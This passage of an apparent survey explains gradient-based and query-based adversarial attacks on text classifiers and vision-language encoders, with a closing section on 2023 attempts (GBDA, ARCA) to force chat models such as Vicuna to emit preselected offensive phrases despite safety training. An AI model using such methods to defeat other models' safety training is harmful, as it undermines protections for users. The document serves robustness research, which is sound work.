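Here $\tilde\pi_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ at position $i$, $g_{ij}$ is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how widely the weights spread across tokens.

In an invented vocabulary of three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the noise is 0.1, 1.5 and −0.3, the totals are 2.1, 2.5 and −0.3. At a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.39, 0.58 and 0.04, which is a substantial mixture. At 0.1 they are 0.02, 0.98 and almost 0, which is close to choosing the second token outright. Across random draws of the noise, the probability that a token has the highest total equals its softmax probability, so the mixtures imitate the random choice of real tokens. A lower temperature makes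 the imitation closer but the gradients more erratic. Because the noise is added to the scores, the weights vary smoothly with the scores, and gradients can pass from the loss back to $\Theta$.

### Fooling the model while keeping the text readable

An attack that only tried to fool the classifier could replace the whole text. GBDA therefore minimises the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\Big[\ell_{\text{margin}}+\lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde\pi)+\lambda_{\text{sim}}\big(1-R_{\text{BERT}}(x,\tilde\pi)\big)\Big].$$

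The first is the margin loss described earlier, with a margin of 3, 5 or 10.

The second term measures fluency. Each token's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that a left-to-right language model gives it. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "car" 0.01, the penalties are 0.69 and 4.61, and an equal mixture of the two tokens has the mean penalty, 2.65. The language model must share the classifier's vocabulary, or the weights would refer to the wrong tokens. No suitable left-to-right model existed for BERT's vocabulary, so Guo and colleagues trained one.

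The third term uses BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. Using the vectors that a language model computes for tokens in context, it compares each token in the original with the most similar token in the altered text:

$$R_{\text{BERT}}(x,x')=\sum_i w_i \max_j v_i^{\top}v'_j .$$

Here $v_i$ and $v'_j$ are the vectors of tokens in the two texts, and the weights $w_i$ are larger for rarer words. Both penalties are soft, so a large enough gain on one term can offset a worse score on another. Guo and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ to 1 and chose $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ between 20 and 200 by testing on separate data.

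For each text, GBDA takes 100 steps with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each score. Every step averages the loss over ten random mixtures. GBDA then draws real tokens from the finished table and runs the classifier on the resulting text. Some of these texts fail to fool the classifier because the search used mixtures instead of real tokens, so the attacker can draw up to 100 texts and stop at the first that works. About 2% of the tokens change when the text is written out and tokenised again, and Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after this step.

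### Results with and without the target's gradients

With full access to the weights, GBDA cut BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, from 97.3% to 4.7% on Yelp reviews, and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB's long film reviews. GPT-2 and the multilingual transformer XLM were about as vulnerable. XLM's accuracy on IMDB fell from 87.6% to 0.1%. Natural language inference was slightly harder to attack, and accuracy stayed between 10% and 14% in some tests.

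An attacker can sample any number of different texts from an optimised table, which makes it useful for transfer attacks. Guo and colleagues optimised the tables on GPT-2, then tried up to 1,000 texts from each on BERT, stopping when BERT's label changed. This attack needs only BERT's labels, not its scores. The results table compares it with the query-based attacks, giving BERT's remaining accuracy and, in brackets, the mean number of queries. The MNLI column covers attacks on the second sentence of each pair.

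| Attack | AG News | Yelp | IMDB | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, from GPT-2 | 8.8% (107) | 2.6% (43) | 8.5% (116) | 2.3% (37) |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6% (213) | 5.1% (273) | 11.4% (454) | 7.9% (19) |
| TextFooler | 12.6% (357) | 6.6% (743) | 13.6% (1,134) | 9.6% (78) |
| BAE | 13.0% (419) | 12.0% (434) | 24.0% (592) | 25.4% (68) |

GBDA left the lowest accuracy in all four columns and used the fewest queries in three, but the query counts understate its computation because they leave out the thousand or so mixtures it ran through GPT-2 for each text. Nearly all the figures for BERT-Attack and TextFooler match those that Li and colleagues published in 2020 for BERT models with slightly different accuracies on clean text, so the attacks may not have been tested on the same copies of BERT. Still, the result shows that an attacker can do much of the computation on a public model and need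 only labels from the target. The same tables worked on three other transformers. RoBERTa was the most resistant on IMDB, with 17.4% accuracy remaining.

Transfer improved when Guo and colleagues lowered the weight on similarity, because bigger changes to a text are more likely to fool models other than the one used in the search.

### The fluency term, the running time and the limits

Guo and colleagues tested the fluency term by comparing texts generated with and without it. One original news story reported that the European Commission was about to approve accession talks with Turkey. With the term, GBDA replaced the Commission with the "eurozone Union" and Turkey with "Barcelona", and GPT-2's classification changed from world news to business. Without it, the altered story contained fragments such as "accessrage". Guo and colleagues give only a few examples and don't count errors, but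 the difference is easy to see. The examples also show that fluent text doesn't necessarily make sense, since Barcelona isn't a candidate for membership of the European Union.

GBDA took about 20 seconds per text, which Guo and colleagues considered comparable to BERT-Attack. Li and colleagues had measured 16 seconds for BERT-Attack on film reviews averaging 215 words. On single sentences, however, Hou and colleagues measured 11.4 seconds for GBDA and 1.7 for BERT-Attack.

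GBDA can replace tokens but can't insert or delete them, because each row of the table belongs to a fixed position. The table is also far larger than the task requires. A text of 43 tokens needs about 1.3 million scores with BERT's vocabulary, although a successful attack usually changes only a few tokens. GBDA later failed against chat models.

### When the correct label changes too

Automatic tests of attacks usually count a changed prediction as an error without checking that the original label still applies. The original label may not apply to some of the MNLI examples that Guo and colleagues chose to illustrate GBDA.

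In one example, the first sentence says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official limits where these are available. The second originally said that there is "no" assigned maximum for pesticides in water, which contradicts the first. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the model changed its answer from contradiction to entailment. The new sentence is awkward, but it no longer denies that limits exist, so a careful reader might well agree with the model, or at least drop the label "contradiction". In another example, the first sentence calls a person the Desert Ghost, and GBDA changed the second from "You're a living desert camel" to "You're a living desert animal". The new claim is weaker, so it may not contradict the first sentence either.

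Inference is especially prone to this problem because the label can depend on one small word, and the problem also occurs with other attacks. *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2022) includes an example whose premise is that an amphitheatre stages rock concerts in summer. The attack changed "Most rock concerts take place" at the amphitheatre to "Many rock concerts take place" there, and the model switched from neutral to entailment. The premise gives no reason to believe "most", but it comes much closer to supporting "many", so the switch is at least defensible. One of the paper's restaurant reviews is a much better adversarial example. The review advised anyone wanting a tasty meal to go elsewhere, and the attack changed its rating for food quality from 0 to 1. The classifier then labelled the review positive, though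 it is still plainly negative.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, proposed that an adversarial text should fool the classifier, resemble the original, read naturally and keep its correct label. They argued that only people can judge whether the label is still correct. Without the label requirement, attacking a sentiment classifier is trivial. When they asked people to judge texts from HotFlip, TextFooler and a third attack, they found that all three succeeded partly by changing the sentiment itself. Training a classifier on such texts with their old labels could teach it mistakes.

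### What cosine similarity leaves out

Guo and colleagues followed common practice by measuring similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole text into one vector. They computed the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered texts. GBDA's white-box attacks on BERT scored between 0.80 and 0.93, which Guo and colleagues described as high.

Such a score measures how much the two texts have in common overall. Xu and colleagues found that it generally agreed with people's judgements of whether one text paraphrased another. But it doesn't account for which words decide the label. In a long review, changing one decisive word may barely move the vector. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" occur in similar contexts, which tends to give them similar vectors. GBDA's BERTScore term also gives common words less weight, so losing a "no" probably lowers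 the score only slightly, even when the label depends on it.

Among query-based attacks, a high similarity score does not guarantee that the altered text keeps its original label. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, BAE had the highest cosine similarity of all the attacks, at 0.90 on Yelp and 0.95 on IMDB, while TextFooler scored 0.74 and 0.86. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label altered reviews from these two datasets and a third. Participants chose the original label for 85.9% of TextFooler's texts but only 55.4% of BAE's, little better than guessing between two labels. The two studies used different texts, so the contrast isn't exact.

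Across nine attacks, the participants gave 28% of the attacked texts a different label from the original. They also disagreed with the official label for 11% of unaltered texts, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. They thought a computer had altered 60% of the attacked texts and 21% of the unaltered ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues included roughly equal numbers of lightly and heavily altered texts where they could, so these averages don't describe what an attacker would usually produce.

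Part of the awkwardness may come from the task itself. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people attacked film reviews by swapping words under rules like those the programs follow. The study found their texts no more natural or grammatical than the programs' texts, including those from TextFooler and BAE.

### How stricter rules change the success rate

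Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, measured how much an attack's success depends on loose rules for acceptable changes. They asked people to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether TextFooler's changes preserved a text's meaning. The average was 3.28, below the paper's proposed minimum of 4. They then used further surveys to set stricter thresholds, raising the required cosine similarity from 0.5 to 0.9 between swapped words and to 0.98 between whole sentences, and added a grammar checker.

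With the new rules, average ratings rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate on BERT across five datasets fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. The rule for individual words caused most of the drop. When Morris and colleagues removed only that rule, success on Yelp rose from 5.3% to 74.6%, whereas removing only the grammar checker raised it to 5.8%. The low rates probably understate how many valid attacks exist, since a strict threshold also rejects good substitutes, but they show that much of the reported success came from changes that people wouldn't accept.

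Morris and colleagues also found that TextFooler's higher reported success rate than an older attack came from accepting worse substitutes. The older attack uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters its best texts. Under identical rules, it succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler, 95.0% to 91.1% with the loose rules and 12.0% to 10.6% with the strict ones, though it needed over forty times as many queries.

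GBDA has no fixed limit on the number of changed words and no minimum similarity. Its average similarity on AG News is 0.82, far below 0.98, although scores from different encoders aren't directly comparable. When Hou and colleagues limited changes to a quarter of the words, GBDA succeeded on 70% of AG News stories. In the original paper, accuracy fell from 95.1% to 2.5%, which corresponds to a success rate of about 97%.

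### Other ways back to real tokens

GBDA was soon one of several methods that optimised continuous values and converted them into tokens. They differ mainly in when they convert. GBDA does so only at the end, while the block-sparse attack of Sadrizadeh and colleagues converts back to real tokens throughout the search.

Their method adds a shift $r_i$ to the embedding of each token and minimises

$$-\mathcal{L}_f(e+r,\,y)+\alpha\sum_i \lVert r_i\rVert_2 ,$$

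where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$. The second term is the total length of the shifts. It pulls on a short shift as strongly as on a long one, so shifts that do little to fool the classifier shrink to zero, and most tokens stay as they were. After each gradient step, the method finds the real token closest in direction to each shifted embedding. If this produces a sentence it hasn't tried, the search continues from there. If it produces a sentence already tried, including the original, the search continues from the shifted embeddings instead. Small steps can therefore add up until they reach another token. The method begins with a large $\alpha$ and lowers it only if the attack fails.

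The block-sparse attack cut GPT-2's accuracy on AG News to 0.4%, compared with 6.6% for GBDA, and on Yelp to 1.8%, compared with 2.9%. Its similarity scores were 0.87 on both datasets, lower than GBDA's 0.90 on AG News and 0.94 on Yelp. Because the block-sparse attack had more success but lower similarity, these figures don't establish which search is better.

*Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (2021) introduced T-PGD, which applies projected gradient descent to the embeddings. It passes the shifted embeddings through several layers of a BERT model and converts the result to text with BERT's head for predicting missing words, rather than choosing the nearest token to each embedding. The head uses context, so it can produce words that fit together. An extra loss term encourages the output to reproduce the original sentence. Without that term, success against BERT on film-review sentences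 rose from 97% to 100%, but similarity fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

T-PGD computes its gradients on the attacker's own copy of BERT and queries the target only for labels. Replacing the gradient-based shifts with random noise of the same mean and variance lowered the success rate against BERT from 97% to 47%, which indicates that the gradients mattered. Training the copy on a different set of film reviews from the target's lowered the rate only from 97% to 93%, so the attacker doesn't need the target's training data.

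In the same study, GBDA succeeded only 54% to 78% of the time, with similarity scores between 0.64 and 0.73, well below the results Guo and colleagues reported. This was also a transfer attack, and many of the test sentences were short, which left fewer places to make a change. Hou and colleagues measured 86% when they attacked BERT with its own gradients on similar sentences, so GBDA's performance evidently depends a good deal on the setting.

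T-PGD's success rates call for the same caution as the others. Three people labelled 100 sentences altered by T-PGD and chose the original label for 68% of them, compared with 92% for unaltered sentences and 48% for sentences altered by BERT-Attack. The classifier's new prediction may therefore have been correct in a substantial minority of T-PGD's successes.

TextGrad, the attack by Hou and colleagues, limits the number of changes more directly. It uses separate variables for where to change the text and which new token to use. Each position has a probability of being changed, and the sum of these probabilities cannot exceed the budget. A second set of probabilities covers a short list of substitutes generated by BERT for each position. With 50 substitutes per position, a sentence of 20 tokens needs 1,020 variables, whereas GBDA needs about 610,000.

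At each step, TextGrad draws 20 random sets of definite choices from these probabilities and runs the classifier on the resulting texts. It averages the gradients, adjusts the probabilities, and projects them back within the budget. Its classifier loss drops to zero once the label changes, and the search then concentrates on fluency. On film-review sentences, TextGrad succeeded against BERT 93.5% of the time and took 3.7 seconds per sentence, compared with 85.7% and 11.4 seconds for GBDA. On AG News, however, an attack without gradients did about as well, succeeding 74.7% of the time to TextGrad's 74.5%.

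Hou and colleagues ran a greedy query-based search on the same lists of substitutes that TextGrad used, much as Morris and colleagues had recommended. Against BERT, the greedy search succeeded on 87.8% of the film-review sentences and 60.4% of the AG News stories, 6 and 14 percentage points below TextGrad. This is better evidence for the value of gradients than comparisons between complete attacks, which also differ in their rules for choosing words.

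Training on TextGrad's altered texts also worked as a defence. An ordinary BERT classifier was only 6.0% accurate on film-review sentences under a strong version of the attack. This training raised that to 50.6%, and raised accuracy under BERT-Attack from 12.6% to 27.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean sentences from 93.1% to 80.4%. Training on shifted embeddings preserved accuracy on clean text, but accuracy under TextGrad was only 10.2%, consistent with the earlier results for HotFlip.

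## 2022–2024: changing text and image together in vision-language encoders

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues compared attacks on vision-language encoders that altered the text, the image or both. Altering both usually did the most damage, but text and image attacks prepared separately could work against each other.

The experiments covered ALBEF, TCL, which has ALBEF's architecture but different training objectives, and two versions of CLIP, one that encodes images with a transformer (CLIP-ViT) and one that uses a convolutional network (CLIP-CNN). All four models can do retrieval, which is finding the right caption for a photograph or the right photograph for a caption. ALBEF and TCL also did visual entailment, deciding whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. In a third task, ALBEF located the part of a picture that a phrase describes. The attacker could change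 each colour value in the image by at most 2/255 and could change one token of the text.

Retrieval has no class label to push the model away from, so the attacks moved embeddings away from their original positions. An attack on ALBEF can target either the outputs of its separate image and text encoders or the output of its fusion module. ALBEF uses the fused output for visual entailment, and changing both image and text to attack that output succeeded on 52.7% of pairs, compared with 39.5% for the separate outputs. It uses both kinds of output for caption retrieval, and on Flickr30K, a set of captioned photographs, success rates for the two targets were similar, at 65.7% and 66.4%.

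### A search for the word, gradients for the pixels

These attacks use gradients only to change the image. They change the text with BERT-Attack, the query-based search that tries substitute words suggested by BERT. Zhang and colleagues had the models' weights but computed no gradient for the text. Their version of the search keeps the substitute that moves the embedding furthest.

Most later studies kept this division, partly because searching for a single word takes little computation. For a twelve-word caption, the search hides each word in turn to find the one that matters most, then tries ten substitutes for it, which takes 22 runs of the model. In *VLATTACK*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023) saw no need for a new text attack because the texts are so short. Questions in one dataset average 6.2 words, and phrases in another average 3.6. Substitutes suggested by BERT also tend to fit the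 sentence, while those chosen by gradient alone may not.

Using gradients for the text half of the attack would make the search much wider. With BERT's vocabulary, one backward pass estimates the effect of about 366,000 possible swaps in a twelve-token caption, whereas the search above tries ten. The same pass can supply the gradients for the pixels, so an attacker could alternate between adjusting the caption and the picture instead of settling the caption first. The gain may be small when only one word can change. Hou and colleagues' gradient search beat a greedy one on text classifiers, but it could change many words, which leaves far more to coordinate. The attacker would also need to re-score the estimates and have some rule to preserve the caption's meaning. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still lists gradient-based word replacement as future work.

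### When two attacks help or hinder each other

Zhang and colleagues' Co-Attack method coordinates changes to the text and image. Their results for CLIP-ViT on Flickr30K give attack success rates for retrieving a photograph's caption, counting only the model's top-ranked result.

| What the attack changes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text alone | 19.6% |
| Image alone | 56.2% |
| Both, prepared separately | 64.0% |
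| Both, with Co-Attack | 73.8% |

A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, helps to interpret the third row. Suppose the pair fails only when both halves fail, and that one half's failure says nothing about the other's. The expected success rate is then

$$1-(1-0.196)(1-0.562)\approx 0.648,$$

or 64.8%, very close to the measured 64.0%. Ren and colleagues reran the attacks, counting only queries that CLIP had originally answered correctly. Their rates of 28.3% for text and 69.6% for images predict 78.2% for the pair, and they measured 78.7%. On average, then, the separate attacks neither helped nor hindered each other on this task, although the totals could hide some queries where they reinforced each other and others where they cancelled.

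The image and text changes showed clearer signs of cancelling each other out in visual entailment. Against ALBEF, changing only the image succeeded on 77.30% of pairs, combining separately prepared image and text changes succeeded on 70.57%, and Co-Attack succeeded on 79.27%. TCL showed the same pattern, with rates of 72.47%, 66.46% and 76.43% in the same order. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, changing the image switched ALBEF's answer from entailment to contradiction, but the attack failed when the sentence was changed too.

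Adding vectors shows how this can happen. Suppose the altered picture shifts the fused embedding by (1, 0) and the altered text shifts it by (−0.8, 0.6). Each shift has length 1, but their sum is (0.2, 0.6), with a length of only about 0.63. If the text had instead shifted the embedding by (0.8, 0.6), the sum would be (1.8, 0.6), about 1.90 long. In general,

$$\lVert\delta_v+\delta_t\rVert^2=\lVert\delta_v\rVert^2+\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2+2\lVert\delta_v\rVert\lVert\delta_t\rVert\cos\beta,$$

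where $\delta_v$ and $\delta_t$ are the shifts caused by the image and the text, and $\beta$ is the angle between them. Below 90 degrees the shifts reinforce each other, and well above it they largely cancel. A real fusion module doesn't simply add the two effects, so this is only an approximation. Still, when Zhang and colleagues measured the angles on entailment pairs, those from separate attacks were spread between 0 and 180 degrees, while those from Co-Attack lay mostly below 90.

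CLIP has no fused embedding, so the attacker tries to drive the separate vectors for a photograph and its caption apart. These vectors start close together, and they still match if the image and text attacks move them in the same direction. The attacker therefore wants a large angle between the two shifts.

Separately prepared image and text changes do not always cancel each other out, even in visual entailment. When Zhang and colleagues attacked ALBEF's fused embedding instead of its final scores, combining the two changes succeeded 52.7% of the time, compared with 42.3% for the image alone and 33.2% for the text alone.

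### Fitting the picture to the altered text

Co-Attack changes the text first, using BERT-Attack, and then leaves it alone. Zhang and colleagues chose this order because a discrete search is hard to steer towards a joint goal, whereas gradient descent on pixels can adapt to whatever text it is given. For ALBEF and TCL, the image attack maximises

$$D\big(F(v',t'),F(v,t')\big)+\alpha\,D\big(F(v',t'),F(v,t)\big).$$

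Here $v$ and $t$ are the original image and text, $v'$ and $t'$ are the altered ones, $F$ is the fused embedding, and $D$ measures the difference between two embeddings. The first term increases with the extra shift that the altered image causes once the text has changed. The second increases with the total shift from the original pair, so an image change that undoes the effect of the altered text makes this term small.

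For CLIP, with $I$ and $T$ as the image and text encoders, the objective becomes

$$D\big(I(v'),I(v)\big)+\alpha\,D\big(I(v'),T(t')\big).$$

The first term moves the image away from its own starting point, and the second moves it away from the altered caption. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 3. Removing the second term weakened the attack, but any weight of 1 or more gave similar results.

The benefit of Co-Attack depends on the model. In Ren and colleagues' rerun of caption retrieval on Flickr30K, Co-Attack raised the success rate against CLIP-ViT from 78.7% to 91.7%, but against ALBEF only from 69.5% to 69.9%. In the original study, Co-Attack did slightly worse than separate text and image attacks against ALBEF in caption retrieval on the larger MSCOCO dataset, with a success rate of 58.8% compared with 60.5%.

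### Trying each half alone first

VLAttack, a method by Yin and colleagues, combines image and text changes only if neither works alone. The attacker uses a public model's gradients to attack a version that someone else has fine-tuned for a particular task. The attacker can't see the fine-tuned weights but can send inputs and see the answers.

VLAttack first changes the image, using PGD to make its features differ from those of the original throughout the public model's layers. Attacking only the last layer might fail, because further training can change that layer's output considerably. If the target model's answer stays the same, VLAttack returns to the original image and tries one-word changes from BERT-Attack, keeping only sentences whose cosine similarity to the original sentence is above 0.95.

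If that also fails, VLAttack ranks the stored sentences by similarity and adjusts the altered picture to each of them in turn, querying the target as it goes. It uses 20 of its 40 image steps on the opening attack and divides the rest among the remaining candidate sentences, so five sentences would get four steps each.

On VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, VLAttack succeeded against the model ViLT 78.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for its image attack alone and 17.2% for its text attack alone. Co-Attack succeeded 35.1% of the time, but VLAttack's image attack alone nearly doubled that, so the comparison is little evidence about the effect of coordinating image and text changes. These figures also can't be compared with Zhang and colleagues' because the limit on image changes was 16/255, eight times theirs.

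Results for another model, BLIP, are better evidence that combining the changes helps. On the same dataset, the image attack succeeded on 25.0% of questions and the text attack on 21.0%. Even with no overlap between these questions, trying each attack alone would have succeeded on only about 46%. VLAttack succeeded on 48.8%, so BLIP answered some questions wrongly only when both inputs changed.

Yin and colleagues also measured the success rate as they added the attack's stages one at a time. The rate rose when they added BERT-Attack to the image attack, rose again when they paired the altered image with the stored sentences, and was highest when they adjusted the image to each sentence.

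The reported success rates overstate the harm, though. Yin and colleagues showed people the original pictures and questions with 650 of the answers that ViLT gave under VLAttack. The majority rating was "definitely wrong" for 287 answers (44%) and "definitely correct" for 307 (47%), whereas the automatically measured success rate was 78%. A question about a picture can have several good answers, so changing the model's answer doesn't always make it wrong.

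### Why joint attacks transferred badly

In VLAttack, the source and target models share a common origin. In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the harder case of transfer between separately trained models. They prepared attacks on ALBEF and measured how often each model then ranked an incorrect caption first. Their method is labeled SGA in the table.

| Target | Text alone | Image alone | Both, separately | Co-Attack | SGA |
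|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF itself | 11.6% | 52.5% | 65.7% | 77.2% | 97.2% |
| TCL | 12.6% | 3.1% | 17.6% | 15.2% | 45.4% |
| CLIP-ViT | 29.3% | 9.0% | 31.2% | 23.6% | 33.4% |
| CLIP-CNN | 32.7% | 10.3% | 32.8% | 25.1% | 34.9% |

Co-Attack's success rate fell from 77.2% on ALBEF to 15.2% on TCL, although the two models have the same architecture. It did worse than pairing separate text and image attacks on all three new target models. When Ren and colleagues reran the comparison, the two methods were about equal on those models, so coordination may not harm transfer, but it doesn't seem to help.

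Lu and colleagues traced many of the failures to the captions. Flickr30K has five captions for each image, but Co-Attack pushes the image away from only one of them. About half of the images that no longer matched any of their captions on ALBEF matched a caption other than the one attacked on TCL. The attack had exploited the way ALBEF relates an image to a single caption, which is slightly different in TCL.

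SGA therefore works with sets of captions and images. First, BERT-Attack changes one word in each of about five captions to move it away from the picture. Then PGD changes the picture to move it away from all the altered captions at once:

$$\max_{v'}\;-\sum_i\sum_s \cos\big(T(t'_i),\,I(g(v',s))\big).$$

Here $t'_i$ is an altered caption, and $g(v',s)$ is the altered picture resized by a factor $s$, from 0.5 to 1.5. A perturbation that works at five sizes and against five captions is less likely to depend on a quirk of the source model. SGA then returns to the original caption and searches for a one-word change that moves the caption away from the altered picture.

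This raised success on TCL to 45.4% and cut the share of TCL pictures that matched another caption from about half to 29%. Using more than one caption improved transfer considerably, but the benefit soon levelled off. Momentum, which is commonly used to improve transfer in image attacks, helped Co-Attack less. It raised success on TCL to 25.4% but lowered it on ALBEF from 77.2% to 64.9%.

### Most of the transfer to CLIP comes from one word

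Lu and colleagues' table also shows that the image and text attacks transfer differently. On ALBEF, the image attack was more effective. On CLIP-ViT, the text attack alone succeeded 29.3% of the time and the image attack alone 9.0%, while SGA, which uses multiple captions and resized images, reached 33.4%. When the models retrieved an image from its caption, SGA led the text attack by only one point, 44.2% to 43.2%. SGA made a large gain only on TCL, a model closely related to ALBEF.

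The changed words did more damage on CLIP than on ALBEF, the model used to choose them, so their effect can't depend much on peculiarities of ALBEF. A pixel change of 2/255 exploits the gradients of a particular encoder, whereas replacing a word gives every model a clearly different input.

Ren and colleagues' tests of defences also suggest that most of the damage comes from losing the original word, whatever replaces it. They assumed a defender who knows which word the attacker changed and either replaces it with a random string or deletes it. This lowered SGA's success rate on CLIP-ViT only from 32.4% to between 27.9% and 30.3%. Compressing the images as JPEGs, which often removes small perturbations, left the rate nearly unchanged at 32.6%.

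As with the attacks on text classifiers, the changed text may no longer mean the same thing. Ren and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind limited how many words could change, but not what the new words could mean. If "dog" becomes "cat" in a caption, a retrieval system is correct to stop returning the photograph of the dog. The success rates for text and joint attacks include such cases, and nobody knows how many.

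### Where the substitute words come from

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed the Collaborative Multimodal Interaction Attack (CMI-Attack) from SGA in *Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision-Language Pre-training Models through Collaborative Multimodal Interaction*. The choice of substitute words made a large difference in this attack. It takes candidates from GloVe, a set of word embeddings in which words that occur in similar contexts lie close together. If GloVe lacks the original word, a language model suggests substitutes. The attack tries each candidate and keeps the one that moves the caption furthest from the picture.

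CMI-Attack still uses a search to change the text. During this search, it also computes the gradient with respect to the pixels and carries it into the image attack, where it influences the direction of the first steps.

Using adversarial examples made on ALBEF to attack TCL, CMI-Attack succeeded in 62.2% of image-to-text retrieval tests, compared with 45.4% for SGA and 49.0% for SGA with momentum. Against CLIP-ViT, it succeeded in 41.8%, compared with 33.4% for SGA. Fu and colleagues also tested the attack's two additions separately, averaging success on TCL across both directions of retrieval. The new source of words accounted for most of the improvement. Success was 51.4% with neither addition, 54.1% with only the carried-over gradient, 62.2% with only the new source of words, and 65.9% with both.

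They also compared sources of substitutes within the full attack:

| Source of substitutes | Success on TCL | Success on CLIP-ViT |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet synonyms | 30.7% | 12.4% |
| Language model's suggestions | 48.7% | 36.6% |
| GloVe neighbours | 61.8% | 41.1% |

Fu and colleagues attribute GloVe's advantage to its use of embeddings, which they argue suits models that place images and text in a shared space. A simpler explanation is that GloVe substitutes words that occur in similar contexts, such as "cat" for "dog", which often changes a caption's meaning in a way that synonyms do not. Telling these explanations apart would require people to judge whether the altered captions still describe the pictures. The low rates for synonyms may best indicate what an attacker can do without changing a caption's meaning.

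### Simpler attacks in 2025 and 2026

Later methods have improved on SGA, again mostly when attacks transfer between related models. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability in Visual-Language Pre-training Models* (2025) reports gains over SGA of 14.75 and 10.05 percentage points in the two retrieval directions when attacks transfer from ALBEF to TCL, but only 3 to 6 points from ALBEF to CLIP.

Other work has questioned whether SGA needs its second round of text changes. *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2026) drops that round, and Ren and colleagues measured the effect. Without it, SGA's success rose from 32.4% to 35.7% on CLIP-ViT and from 35.1% to 42.8% on CLIP-CNN. The extra round pushed pictures and captions further apart on ALBEF, so it seems to have fitted the attack too closely to that source model. For two newer methods built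 on SGA, removing the round changed caption-retrieval success by between −1.7 and +3.1 points, so the extra round takes time but makes little difference there.

Ren and colleagues' own attack, SimVLA, makes one text change followed by one image change. To choose which word to change, it hides each word in turn and measures how far the caption moves from the picture. BERT-Attack measures how far the caption moves from its original meaning, so it may pick a word unrelated to the picture. When attacks made on ALBEF were tested on CLIP-ViT, SimVLA's way of choosing words raised the success rate from 42.9% to 52.5%. The best earlier method in their comparison, which did not include CMI-Attack, reached 37.8%. Changing the picture before the text lowered SimVLA's rate to 41.6%, which supports the order that Zhang and colleagues chose in 2022.

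A larger text budget helps even more. Letting SimVLA change a second word raised its success rate on CLIP-ViT from 52.5% to 69.3%. Raising the pixel limit from 2/255 to 16/255 while still changing only one word gave 72.2%, so one extra word helped nearly as much as an eightfold increase in the pixel limit. Changing five words raised the rate to 93.9%, but a caption with that many changes may describe a different scene.

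Training the image encoder to resist attacks offers little protection against pairs like these. Ren and colleagues tested SGA's pairs on two versions of CLIP trained this way, TeCoA and FARE, and found attack success rates of 58.0% and 41.6%, both higher than on ordinary CLIP. The robust versions may match images and captions less securely to begin with, so changing a word more easily changes the ranking.

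## Early 2023: image attacks control chat models where text attacks fail

An attacker can defeat a vision-language encoder just by making the embeddings of an image and its caption less similar. Controlling a chat model is harder because the attacker has to make it write particular words. In June 2023 Carlini and colleagues tried this on open models, using both text and image attacks. The text attacks rarely worked on Vicuna, whose developers had trained it to avoid harmful replies, but the image attacks worked every time on the multimodal models.

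### Thirty tokens inside a conversation

A chat program doesn't hand the user's message to the model on its own. It joins the whole conversation into one sequence, with marker tokens that show who is speaking. After the latest message it adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. The model therefore receives

$$P_{\text{pre}}\,\Vert\,X\,\Vert\,P_{\text{post}},$$

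where $X$ is the attacker's text, $P_{\text{pre}}$ and $P_{\text{post}}$ are the parts the attacker can't change, and $\Vert$ means that one part follows another. The final tokens before the reply are always the program's own, so the attacker has to influence the reply from further back.

Carlini and colleagues took harmless conversations from a public collection, cut each to a random length and let the attacker add thirty tokens. The attacker tried to make the model produce a preselected offensive phrase of one to three tokens. They tested GBDA, the 2021 attack that optimises a distribution over tokens, and ARCA, a newer search. The table shows the success rates with the added tokens placed before or after the user's question.

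| Model | ARCA, before | GBDA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 12% | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 1% | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 0% | 8% | 1% |

GPT-2 was not trained as a chatbot. LLaMA, a language model from Meta, was trained to chat but had no safety training, and Vicuna is a version of LLaMA with safety training. When the added tokens came after the question, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on LLaMA and only 8% on Vicuna, which suggests that safety training helped. But when the tokens came before the question, ARCA did no better on LLaMA than on Vicuna, so a low success rate can have causes other than safety training.

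### How ARCA searches

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) presents ARCA, a method for finding prompts that expose a model's errors. For example, ARCA found the prompt "Oklahoma Senator", which GPT-2 continues with the name of John Cornyn, who represents Texas.

ARCA changes one token at a time while the others stay fixed, a procedure called coordinate ascent. Like AutoPrompt, it draws up a shortlist with a first-order estimate and then runs the model on each candidate. But AutoPrompt takes the gradient only at the current token, whereas ARCA puts $k$ random tokens in the position, one after another, and averages their gradients:

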